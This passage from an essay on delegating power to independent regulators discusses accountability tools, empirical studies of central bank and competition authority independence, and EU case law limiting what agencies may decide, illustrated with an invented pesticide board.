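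None of the eight tools requires a president or minister to be able to command the agency. *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein, 2024) tested an assumption American judges often make, that such command is what makes an agency accountable to the public. Nearly 5,400 people each read one of fifteen short descriptions of an agency facing a decision and rated how accountable the agency was "to people like you". Telling them that the president could appoint the agency's leaders, fire them at will or review its rules did not raise the ratings, and in some versions it lowered them. The experiments measured how accountable an agency seems, not whether anyone has to answer for its decisions, but they are evidence against the claim that the public experiences presidential control as accountability.

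Bernstein and Rodríguez, in *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, look for accountability inside the agencies. In interviews, officials said they constantly had to justify their positions to colleagues, other offices and affected groups. I would give this less weight, because officials have an interest in describing their work that way and colleagues are a much weaker forum for accountability than a court.

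### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways that legislators oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble themselves, for example by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules that let other people spot trouble and complain, and they act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that scholars who accused the US Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee agencies were looking only for police patrols. ClientEarth's complaint about Cruiser SB was a fire alarm, although a watchdog responded to it rather than Parliament.

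Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. They spend no time inspecting decisions that turn out to be fine, they know that at least one group cares about the problem, and they can take credit for fixing it. A patrol may find faults that no voter has noticed. (The complaint about neglect was probably overdone in any case. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than earlier research suggested.)

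An alarm works only if someone raises it and a legislator responds. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that individual legislators have to decide to intervene, and that we know little about when they do. Beekeepers have an association and a lawyer to complain for them, while people who each lose a few pounds a year have neither. A complaint is also a kind of biased advice. A growers' union that says a refusal will ruin its members has the same reason to exaggerate as the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) therefore reopened the question of what legislators can learn from either method. In McCubbins's later summary of their work, delegation can succeed if the legislator can tell good decisions from bad ones, or if the agency has some incentive to care about the legislator's interests.

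Alarms work well for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. Patrols are justified where the first serious failure could be a disaster, as at a nuclear plant, because a complaint could come too late.

### Steering an agency in advance

McCubbins went on to argue, with Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, that legislators can control much of what an agency does by choosing its procedures before it decides anything. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce that they are considering a rule, take comments, and connect the decision to the evidence. These requirements seem meant to ensure fairness, and they also prevent an agency from surprising Congress with a finished policy that already has many supporters. Interested groups learn early what is coming and have time to alert legislators.

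Procedures can also favour one side, which the three call stacking the deck. The strongest example is the burden of proof. An American drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could sell a new chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency proved it was hazardous. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that the agency had not managed to regulate any of the 50,000 chemicals under its jurisdiction, apart from those posing an imminent risk. Because the agency lost when the evidence was unclear, Congress didn't need to tell it to go easy on chemical companies.

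Procedures stacked in favor of particular interests tend to outlast the politicians who wrote them. They therefore extend one legislature's control over the agency and insulate the agency from later legislatures, so its independence is hard to represent on a single scale.

The evidence that this works as intended is mixed. Balla, in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined a reform of what the US Medicare programme pays doctors. The agency was more responsive to doctors who expected cuts than to those the reform was meant to help, the opposite of what we would expect if consultation favoured the intended beneficiaries. The study covers only one agency and one reform, and Balla doesn't conclude that Congress lacked influence by other routes. Woods surveyed American state officials and found that where agencies had to carry out cost-benefit analysis, officials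 saw elected politicians as having less influence over rules. If that is right, a requirement that makes an agency explain itself better can also protect it from politicians.

### Tucker's tests

Besides a commitment problem, Tucker's conditions for insulating a body are a clear goal that people can monitor, wide support for that goal, and no big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. The full list in The American Interest's review of his *Unelected Power* (2018) also requires lasting support, a task that doesn't generally shift the balance of political power, and confidence that the available policy instruments work.

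The condition about instruments is easy to overlook. A central bank knows roughly what a higher interest rate does, but a new regulator may have a clear goal and no reliable way to reach it. If so, the regulator is still experimenting, and insulation only shields those experiments from political control.

A second group of rules concerns how to delegate. The legislature should set the objective itself, after a public debate. It should preferably set one goal. If it sets several, it should rank them clearly, as Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains, because an agency with three equal goals can justify almost any decision by one of them. When a crisis pushes the agency to the edge of its mandate, elected politicians should decide what happens next, as Tucker argues in Chicago Booth's *The Reluctant Central Banker*.

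Tucker (2023), in *Unelected Power*, also distinguishes vague statutes from tasks that should not have been delegated. If an agency's task could pass the tests but its statute is vague, a better statute would fix the problem. If the task could never pass, no redesign will help and politicians should take it back. When politicians keep a task that could pass, the public loses the benefits of delegating it.

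The word "big" is the weak point, because every decision by a regulator costs somebody money and Tucker offers no measure of how much is too much. He concedes in The Regulatory Review that only the political process can decide what counts as political. The tests are therefore more useful for structuring a legislative debate than for ending it, and this limitation will matter for AI too.

### One invented board

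Suppose Parliament creates a Pesticide Board to decide emergency applications like the one for Cruiser SB. Under current law, the task fails Tucker's condition about gains and losses, so Parliament itself first weighs farm incomes against bees. The new law requires the Board to refuse any product that it expects to raise yearly losses of bee colonies by more than one percentage point, and to approve any other product if there is an emergency. The number is invented, and toxicologists would argue about how to estimate the increase. The limit might not keep its support after an election, so it is somewhat optimistic to say that the Board meets the condition of lasting support.

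Ministers nominate the Board's five members, and a parliamentary committee must approve them. Members serve for ten years, with one term ending every two years, so a new government waits four to six years for a majority of its own appointees, or less if members resign early. Ministers can dismiss members only for stated faults and cannot instruct them. The members elect their chair and hire their own staff. They stay on until a successor takes office, so that ministers gain nothing by leaving seats empty. A levy on pesticide sales funds the Board.

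To restore accountability, the Board consults before each decision and publishes its votes and reasons. Courts can review its decisions, a committee questions it every year, and the national auditor inspects its work. Parliament can override the Board by passing a law, and the Board's powers expire after fifteen years.

Most of these tools leave each other alone, but some don't:

| Pair | Do they conflict? |
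|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal and published reasons | No |
| Own funding and audit | No |
| Ban on instructions and court review | No |
| Ministerial appointment and narrow mandate | No; the mandate limits what a loyal appointee can do |
| Five-member board and clear blame | Somewhat, unless the votes are public |
| Own funding and yearly hearings | Somewhat; the committee can't threaten the budget |
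| Ban on instructions and override | Yes for a minister's veto, less for an act of Parliament |
| Ten-year terms and an early expiry date | Yes |

Accountability tools conflict with independence when they give politicians back a threat that insulation had removed. If ministers could veto the Board's decisions, they would not need to instruct it. An override by act of Parliament would at least require a public vote, though that vote is easier to win in Britain than in Washington because the government usually controls the Commons. An expiry date after five years would make members worry about renewal halfway through their first terms. Setting it at fifteen years would only delay that worry.

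Measures that protect a regulator's independence can also conflict with one another. If applicants' fees funded the Board, it would be independent of the Treasury but would need growers to keep applying. The levy on all sales reduces that dependence, but the Board still gets more money when farmers spray more.

Jamison suggests that when one safeguard weakens, others can partly replace it. If ministers gained the right to dismiss members at will, the one-point limit, the published votes and the courts would still make it hard to force through a product against the evidence.

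A board can also have little independence and little accountability. If ministers could dismiss its members at will and the board had no duty to publish reasons, a minister could settle an application by telephone without anyone outside learning who had decided it. Parliament could restore the members' job security to make the board more independent, restore the duty to publish reasons to make it more accountable, or do both.

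## Whether independent bodies decide better: the measurements

Real agencies differ in many of the ways Parliament could vary the Pesticide Board, so researchers can check whether the more independent ones do better work. They have done this most often for central banks, because inflation is an obvious measure of success. In every such study, they first have to give a numerical score to the independence a statute grants.

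### Scoring a statute

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) built the best-known index for central banks in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They asked 16 questions about each bank's legal position, covering the governor's job, the power to set monetary policy, the bank's official goals and its freedom to refuse loans to the government. Every answer earns between 0 and 1. Gilardi (2002) adapted the method to regulators in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*. Both indices include a question about dismissal:

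| What the law says about dismissing the head | Cukierman and colleagues | Gilardi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The government may do so as it pleases | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Pesticide Board, whose members ministers can dismiss only for stated faults, would score 0.67 on Gilardi's question about dismissal. For central banks, dismissal is one of four questions about the governor, which together make up a fifth of the total score. Replacing dismissal at will with for-cause protection therefore raises a bank's score by only about 0.04. Limits on lending to the government count for half the total.

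The indices differ in how they score matters that a law leaves out. If a law does not mention dismissal, for example, it might mean that nobody can dismiss the governor, or that the government can do so at any time. The answer may depend on the rest of the country's administrative law.

The weights are also a matter of judgment, unless researchers estimate them from the data. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, estimate them for competition authorities. They treat independence as a hidden trait and give more weight to provisions that tend to appear alongside other signs of it. The length of board members' terms gets a weight of 1.3, the length of the head's term 0.2, and control of the budget roughly zero. They dropped the question of who makes the appointments because the answers had no relation to the rest.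 Appointments can still matter, since an agency could score high even if the government controlled it entirely by choosing its head.

The way researchers measure independence can affect their results. When Hanretty and Koop replaced an older index of regulators' independence with their own, some earlier conclusions about its causes and consequences changed.

The law leaves out much of what happens in practice. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016, which record more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6, under much the same statute. *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies* (Policy & Politics, 2025) describes a study of 49 regulators in nine countries, in which scores for the law often differed widely from scores for actual practice.

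Researchers have tried to measure conduct directly. Cukierman and colleagues counted how often central bank governors left office, reasoning that governments get rid of governors who resist them. But a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades and look independent by this measure. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used appointments of chief executives as a proxy for the actual independence of regulators in Western Europe, and found that regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent. This result is more encouraging than Gilardi and Maggetti's data on 16 regulators, and suggests that statutory scores provide some information about actual independence, at least in established democracies.

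### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence showed no relation to unemployment, growth or how much growth varied from year to year. The result on variation fits poorly with Rogoff's model, in which a conservative central banker lowers inflation but makes output swing more.

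Later studies covered many more countries and had less consistent results. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies. They found signs of publication bias towards studies showing that independence lowers inflation, but an effect remained after they corrected for this. In a separate analysis of more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, they let the effect differ between countries and found it in only a minority of them.

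Most studies of central bank independence compare countries that differ in much besides their central bank laws, and pooling the studies can't fix this flaw. Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that a financial sector that strongly dislikes inflation, and has the political influence to act on it, produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. If he is right, passing the same law in a country without such a lobby would do little to lower inflation. Similarly, German voters might have punished an inflationary government even if the Bundesbank had taken orders from it.

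Inflation may also affect a central bank's independence. A government with low inflation has little reason to quarrel with its central bank. A government with runaway inflation may fire the governor, so rapid turnover looks like a cause of inflation when it is partly a result. It may also reform the bank when the crisis is at its worst, and inflation would probably have fallen afterwards even without the reform.

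Newer data allow researchers to compare a country with itself before and after a reform. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli 2024) scores the laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and records 370 reforms. Such comparisons control for permanent national differences, such as a long-standing fear of inflation, but not for the crisis that prompted the reform. Romelli also finds that legal independence has kept rising, with renewed momentum since 2016. Because the index scores only laws, it would miss a period in which politicians put more pressure on central banks without changing their statutes.

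Drechsel studies presidential pressure on the Fed. A president's contacts with the Fed are poor evidence of pressure on their own, since a president may simply want advice in a recession. The study therefore relies on an episode where historians have good evidence of the motive. In 1971 Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the next year's election. Drechsel then uses a statistical model of the US economy to look for other quarters with the same pattern, in which contacts rise, interest rates fall and prices go up.

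Drechsel estimates that pressure producing ten extra contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by one percentage point immediately and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. The estimates show little sign of a gain in output and no change in unemployment.

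Drechsel defines political pressure partly by an initial rise in prices, so only the size and persistence of that rise are findings. The result for output is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. It also fits the commitment model, in which only unexpected inflation raises output, because Drechsel finds that political pressure raises expected inflation much more than an ordinary interest rate cut does. Newspapers reported on the pressure, so people could anticipate the inflation.

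The United States also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could also have caused the inflation that followed. Drechsel looked for a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the contacts, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to those for Nixon's alone. The study covers only one country, and most of the pressure comes from one decade, but it avoids the problem of comparing different countries, such as Germany and New Zealand.

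Bianchi and colleagues (2023) used a much shorter window, comparing financial markets just before and just after tweets in which President Trump criticised the Fed. They found that traders expected lower interest rates after the tweets, so traders thought that pressure worked, at least a little. The window is too short to show whether they were right.

### Competition authorities

Regulators have no performance measure equivalent to the inflation rate. For competition authorities, which block mergers and punish cartels, Koop and Hanretty used annual star ratings from the trade publication *Global Competition Review*. The ratings combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, with the judgment of the publication's staff. The data include 315 ratings of authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014.

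An authority with average characteristics had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars out of five. Moving its legal independence into the top fifth raised that chance to just over 40%, a bigger improvement than adding 100 staff. Moving its formal accountability into the top fifth lowered the chance to 11.6%, though this link was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

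The accountability result may reflect the effect of reporting duties more than of accountability in general, because most of the provisions that Koop and Hanretty counted require authorities to send politicians annual plans, budgets and reports. They did not count court review or published reasons, which could have a different effect. They also suggest that an authority that expects to explain itself to politicians may start to anticipate what those politicians want. Formal independence and accountability were almost uncorrelated, so legislators were not simply trading one for the other.

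The independence result has weaknesses too. *Global Competition Review* gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including cases against former state monopolies, so its raters may be rewarding independence as well as the quality it is supposed to produce. The ratings also barely change from year to year, so the 315 ratings contain much less information than 315 independent observations would. Some authorities do not fit the pattern. Germany's ended the period with five stars despite one of the lowest scores for legal independence, while Mexico's had three stars despite the highest legal independence score.

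Koop and Hanretty also left out authorities inside ministries, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department. So their results can support making an independent authority more independent, but they can't show that an independent authority does better than a ministry.

Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, did include countries without a separate authority, scoring their independence as zero. He measured economic outcomes instead of ratings. His theory was that foreign investors would trust a country whose government couldn't tell the authority to favour local firms, and that firms would be less willing to fix prices there. Across 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009, legal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or consumer prices.

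A competition authority's work affects these outcomes only indirectly. Breaking up a cement cartel, for example, may change a national price index too little to detect. None of the economic or political factors in Guidi's full model explained foreign investment either, so the model was not a sensitive test. In earlier work, *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?*, he found that more independent authorities investigated more cases. But an authority might investigate more cases because it catches more offenders or because it fails to deter them.

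Guidi suggests that investors may ignore the statute and look at how independent an authority is in practice. He measured only statutory independence, so this remains a possible explanation for his result, though people sometimes cite him as having shown it. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says that he confirmed Ma's (2010) finding that actual independence improved merger control and independence on paper did not.

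### Other regulators and the effect of lobbying

According to Bruegel's summary of a review by Koop and Jordana (2022), studies of utility and financial regulators found either a significant benefit from independence or no significant effect. *Regulatory quality and performance in EU network industries* belongs with the second group. Across telecoms, gas and electricity in 15 EU countries, measures of how well governments had designed their regulators were mostly unrelated to market performance.

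The effect of independent regulators on utilities is hard to measure because governments often set up a regulator in the same years they opened the market to competition. If phone calls then got cheaper, the regulator or the new competitors could be the cause. A modest effect could produce the mix of benefits and null results, but the same mix would also appear if independence did nothing and researchers tended to publish encouraging results.

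Political independence may not help much if the industry has its own ways of influencing the regulator. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that US bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. The percentage is relative, so if regulators acted against 10 in every 100 banks that didn't lobby, they would act against between 5 and 6 in every 100 similar banks that did.

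A simple comparison couldn't separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between the banks. For example, a bank might lobby because it was already in trouble, which would hide some of the benefit it got. Lambert therefore used instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that changes how much a bank lobbies but affects enforcement in no other way. If such a factor exists, studying the differences in lobbying it causes is nearly as good as running an experiment. Nobody can fully prove that the factor has no other effect on enforcement, so the causal claim depends on how believable that assumption is.

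Lambert also found that the lobbying banks took more risks and performed worse, which fits capture better than the idea that regulators were lenient because these banks were sound. A possible innocent explanation is that banks that lobby give regulators useful information, and regulators with limited time then investigate other banks first. A Cato Institute brief on the research acknowledges that this explanation is hard to rule out.

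The design can show that lobbying works on the bank regulators America has, several of which don't depend on Congress for their yearly budgets. Because it doesn't compare regulators with more and less independence from politicians, it can't show whether lobbying would work better or worse on a ministry.

Bruegel reports that Mehta and colleagues (2020) found US authorities treated mergers relatively favourably when the firms were in the districts of powerful members of the congressional committees overseeing antitrust. Insulation is meant to reduce this kind of political influence, so the finding suggests that American merger control, which an independent commission shares with the Justice Department, is not insulated enough.

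### Trust, turnout and backlash

Even if delegation improves decisions, it might leave voters feeling that elections don't matter. In Feinstein's experiment, an agency seemed less accountable when people read that it was insulated from the president, and less accountable still when they read that the president controlled it. The average ratings were 3.82 out of 7 with a neutral description, 3.67 with insulation and 3.43 with presidential control. Both differences are small compared with the variation in individual answers, which was typically about two points. A few sentences in an online survey also can't reproduce the experience of losing a job because of a central bank's interest rates.

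Trust in real institutions seems to depend heavily on events. Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca (2013) attributed the fall in public trust in the European Central Bank during the financial crisis largely to the worsening economy, banking problems and a general loss of trust in European institutions. The bank's legal independence had not changed, so it can't explain the fall by itself. It may have made trust harder to restore, because voters who blamed the bank could not vote out its leaders.

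None of the studies described here measures turnout or support for anti-establishment parties before and after a government delegates a decision. The effect of a single agency would be hard to detect because many issues affect how people vote. The effect of Europe's big waves of delegation would be hard to separate from the effects of privatisation and closer EU integration, which happened at the same time. Governments had rarely taken powers back by 2022, which is weak evidence against a general backlash. Politicians may have left those powers with agencies, even if voters objected, because they liked having somebody else to blame.

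Researchers have also not put the gains and the democratic losses on a common scale. Koop and Hanretty say that whether better competition enforcement justifies taking it out of ordinary politics is a question of values. Even with a precise estimate of the gain, people would still have to judge how much of voters' control is worth giving up for it.

### Fields where success is hard to see

Koop and Hanretty see no reason to think their findings apply only to competition authorities, although they warn that capture is more likely where a regulator deals with a single industry. The argument from expertise probably applies to technical regulators too, since chemists and engineers also work better when nobody tells them what to find. The evidence is harder to transfer, because it comes from bodies whose performance is easy to observe. A central bank gets a new inflation figure every month, and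 hundreds of lawyers see how a competition authority handles its cases.

A regulator whose main job is to prevent rare disasters gets much less feedback. Suppose a good regulator allows a disaster in 1% of years and a bad one in 2%. Over ten years, the good one has a 90% chance of a clean record and the bad one has an 82% chance. To tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 years of data on each, while Koop and Hanretty had 315 yearly ratings in total. Anyone using disasters to judge whether an independent regulator of frontier AI was doing better than a ministry would face the same problem.

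Researchers could instead rate the regulator's work, as *Global Competition Review* does, by asking specialists whether its investigations are thorough and its reasoning is sound. Such ratings would help detect sloppy work but would be less useful for detecting a mistaken belief that the specialists share. In a small field, many of those specialists will also have worked for the regulator or the firms it regulates.

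Of these results, Lambert's may carry over most easily. A firm knows when a regulator has opened a case against it, even if the public does not know whether its product is safe. The firm therefore has as much reason to lobby as a bank does, and if the regulator is too lenient, years may pass before anyone else can tell.

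## How much power EU law allows an agency to hold

The British Parliament could give the invented Pesticide Board almost any mandate, but the EU's legislators could not. This is because the EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, and the treaties divide those powers among its institutions. The Commission proposes laws and enforces many of them. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, pass the laws, and the Court of Justice reviews what the others do. Lawyers call this division the institutional balance, and an agency with real power of its own could upset it.

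The treaties don't specify how much power an agency may have. They let people challenge an agency's acts in court, which implies that agencies can act, but no article provides for giving them powers. *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (European Law Blog, 2014) quotes the Court acknowledging this. The judges have therefore had to set the limits themselves, through the Meroni doctrine, a line of case law that began in 1958 with a dispute over scrap metal.

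### Meroni: who sets the levy?

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the EU, was short of scrap iron, and its steelmakers had to import some at a higher price. The High Authority, the predecessor of today's Commission, arranged to pay importers the difference so that expensive imports wouldn't raise the price of local scrap. A levy on steelmakers that used scrap funded the payments. Two bodies under Belgian private law ran the scheme and set the levy's rate.

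Two Italian sister companies called Meroni did not pay, and in October 1956 the High Authority ordered them to. They asked the Court to annul the orders. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, examined the case file and found that the companies complained mainly about bills they couldn't check and about unfairness to small firms. They pointed out that a private association founded by big steel companies was collecting the statistics in Italy, which was in effect a complaint about capture.

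The Court annulled the orders. If the High Authority had set the levy itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish its data, so that judges could check the result. It had not imposed these duties on the Brussels bodies, so it had given them a power with fewer limits than its own. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, would have decided the case on that ground alone. According to Patrin, he would probably have accepted the scheme if it had given companies proper protection in court.

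The judges also distinguished two kinds of delegation. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because it has already made the important choices and a court can check each decision against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would replace its own, which the Court called an "actual transfer of responsibility". The Coal and Steel treaty set several goals that could conflict, and Chamon explains in *EU agencies* that the Court thought reconciling them took genuine discretion. The treaty had given that task to certain institutions and limited their powers, which protected companies like Meroni. The High Authority could veto the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough for it to retain responsibility for them.

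Few lawyers paid attention to the ruling until the 1990s, when the EU began creating agencies in large numbers.

### Romano: the force of law

The second old case, *Romano v INAMI* (1981), concerned the exchange rate for converting an Italian pension into Belgian francs. A commission of national officials, which coordinated social security for migrant workers, had decided which rate to use. A labour tribunal in Brussels asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether that decision was binding.

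In *Romano*, the Court held that an administrative body could not adopt "acts having the force of law". One reason, as European Law Blog explains, was the risk that nobody could challenge such acts before the Court. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, takes the judgment to mean that agencies could make only non-binding decisions. The EU soon stopped following so strict a rule. By 2010, Chamon could list five agencies with power to bind outsiders, including the offices that register EU trade marks and plant varieties. But these agencies mostly ruled on individual applications, and it remained doubtful after *Romano* whether an agency could bind a whole market.

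### Short selling: discretion within limits

A short seller sells shares without owning them, hoping to buy them more cheaply before having to deliver them. In a panic, this can push prices down faster. In 2012, after the financial crisis, the EU passed a regulation that let one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Britain, home to Europe's largest financial centre, asked the Court to strike down this power. Britain argued that the regulation gave ESMA very large political discretion, contrary to Meroni, and a power to make general rules, contrary to Romano.

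In January 2014 the Court rejected every argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014) lists the limits on ESMA's power that persuaded the Court. ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that has cross-border implications, and only if national authorities have done nothing or not enough. It must consider how far its measure would deal with the threat, and the measure must not harm market efficiency out of proportion to the benefit. ESMA must also consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. It must notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission can add more detailed criteria for what counts as a threat.

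The Court called this power "precisely delineated", but the regulation leaves room for judgment. It gives ESMA no formula for deciding whether a ban on short selling would do more harm than good, and two competent economists could easily disagree. The regulation does specify the purpose of the power and the order of priority between ESMA and national authorities. Simoncini concludes that the Court now accepts some discretion where a task needs a high degree of expertise and judges can review the result.

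On Romano, the judges relied on the Lisbon Treaty. Since it took effect in 2009, people have been able to challenge agencies' acts in court, including acts of general application, so the judges reasoned that the treaties must allow agencies to adopt such acts. The Court presented its decision as consistent with Romano, but the 2019 article *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* describes the older doctrine as superseded. On either view, an agency can now make binding rules for a whole market if the legislature limits the power tightly enough.

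Britain also objected to the regulation's legal basis. The EU had passed it under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets a majority of governments adopt laws that harmonise the single market. The Advocate General thought the EU should have used another article, which requires unanimity and would have let Britain veto the power. The Court disagreed and held that harmonisation can include setting up an expert body and letting it take decisions about particular products or firms.

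### Failing banks: who really decided?

On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank announced that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with large failing banks, adopted a scheme to sell the bank to Banco Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. Shareholders and some creditors lost their money, but depositors did not.

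Several investors sued the Board, and the dispute that reached the Court of Justice was about whether they had sued the right body. That depended on who had made the decision. If the Board had made it alone, the Board might have held more power than Meroni allows. The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted in 2022 that investors could challenge the Board's scheme directly. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in June 2024. It held that the scheme had no binding force until the Commission endorsed it, so the investors should have challenged the endorsement.

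The procedure leaves little time for review. The Board sends its scheme to the Commission as soon as it adopts it, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary parts. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also propose that the Council object, either because a rescue would not be in the public interest or because the scheme would use the wrong amount from the industry's rescue fund. If the Council finds no public interest in a rescue, the bank goes into ordinary winding-up under national law. After any other objection, the Board has eight hours to rewrite the scheme.

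The Court thought this arrangement kept responsibility with the Commission and the Council. Unlike the High Authority in 1958, they can replace the Board's assessment with their own. A Commission representative also attends the Board's meetings, so the scheme should not surprise the Commission. Simoncini reports that Chamon found the second point unconvincing, because the High Authority had also had an observer with a veto.

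Another difficulty is that the General Court allowed the Commission to rely on the Board's reasons instead of writing its own. Brito Bastos, another critic whom Simoncini cites, objects that outsiders then can't tell whether the Commission exercised its own judgment or merely approved somebody else's. The Court of Justice answers that the Commission adopts those reasons as its own and has to defend them in court. Investors can therefore sue the Commission, but that is weak evidence that it gave the reasons much thought overnight.

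The Latvian bank ABLV argued that the Board had no power to decide against rescuing it. The bank could no longer make payments in dollars after the US Treasury proposed, on 13 February 2018, to designate it a money-laundering concern. Ten days later the European Central Bank found that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The Board agreed, but decided that resolution was not necessary in the public interest.

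Budinska's *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine* explains that the question was whether the Board could decide this without the Commission's approval. Advocate General Biondi gave an opinion on 13 May 2025. On 11 December 2025, the Court ruled that the Board could, and dismissed the bank's appeal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest December 2025* (2026) gives two reasons why the Single Resolution Board's refusal to rescue a bank did not breach Meroni. First, to refuse a rescue, the Board only has to find that one of the legal conditions is missing. It doesn't choose between ways of rescuing the bank, which would require balancing financial stability against national budgets and creditors' interests. Second, a refusal commits no money and imposes no measures; it only ends the procedure. The Court added that its Banco Popular judgment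 had concerned only rescue schemes and had never meant that the Board could take no binding decisions.

The two bank judgments are less consistent than this suggests. "Public interest" is the vaguest of the conditions, and the Board applies it in both situations. The Council can overrule the Board's finding that a rescue is in the public interest, but no political institution has to agree to a finding that it is not. The Board has about as much discretion in both cases, so the difference must lie mostly in the consequences of its decision. EU judges seem more willing to let an agency say no on its own than to let it spend money or impose losses.

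### A test, and two invented powers

The Court has never published a checklist, but its rulings suggest four questions to ask about a proposed power:

- Who confers it? The EU legislature can give an agency a power by regulation. An institution that passes on its own power can't make it wider or drop the duties attached to it.
- How precise are the criteria? The legislature should already have chosen between conflicting goals.
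- Does the task need technical expertise? The Court relied on this in 2014, although it did not clearly make it a requirement.
- Can a court review the result? Somebody must be able to sue, and the judges need reasons and criteria to check the decision against.

Suppose the EU legislature created a pesticides agency and considered two powers for it. Under the first, the agency could suspend sales of a seed treatment for up to three months if soil residues in at least two member states exceeded a limit set in the regulation and the national authorities had not acted. Under the second, it could ban any pesticide if it judged that the harm to nature outweighed the value to farming. In both cases, the agency would have to publish its reasons, and manufacturers could sue.

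| Question | Three-month suspension | Ban after weighing harm and value |
|---|---|---|
| Who confers it? | The EU legislature | The EU legislature |
| How precise are the criteria? | A measured limit and a fixed order of action | The agency's own opinion |
| Is expertise needed? | Yes, to measure and interpret residues | Yes for the harm, no for the weighing |
| Can a court review it? | Yes, against the limit | Only the evidence and the procedure |
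| Likely result | Lawful | Unlawful |

The second power fails because it lacks criteria, which also weakens judicial review. A judge could check whether the agency had read the studies on bees, but would have no standard for deciding whether it had put too much weight on protecting them.

The legislature could make the power lawful by weighing the competing interests itself, as Parliament did when it set the Pesticide Board's limit on bee losses. Or it could follow the Banco Popular model and let the agency propose bans that take effect only if the Commission endorses them. The Commission would also have the right to substitute its own view for the agency's.

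Many real proposals would fall between these two. For example, a power to suspend sales during "a serious threat to pollinators", after considering the cost to farmers, would be about as precise as ESMA's. It would probably be lawful if it were temporary and applied only after national authorities had failed to deal with the threat, but this isn't certain.

### What even the Commission may not decide

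The treaties have detailed rules for delegating power to the Commission, but not for delegating it to agencies. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a law can let the Commission supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and it can let the Parliament or the Council revoke the power or block a measure.

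Under Article 291, member states normally put EU laws into effect, but where a law needs uniform conditions across the EU, that law gives the Commission, or occasionally the Council, the power to set them. National governments supervise the Commission through comitology, the system of member-state committees that vote on its implementing measures. The EU's 2018 ban on using thiamethoxam outdoors was one such measure.

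Article 290 reserves the "essential elements" of a subject to the legislature. The leading case on what counts as essential is Parliament v Council (C-355/10). An EU law on borders allowed additional surveillance measures, and in 2010 the Council used it to adopt rules for sea patrols that the border agency Frontex coordinated. The rules let guards board and seize ships and take the people on them to a country outside the EU. The European Parliament argued that only a new law could grant these powers.

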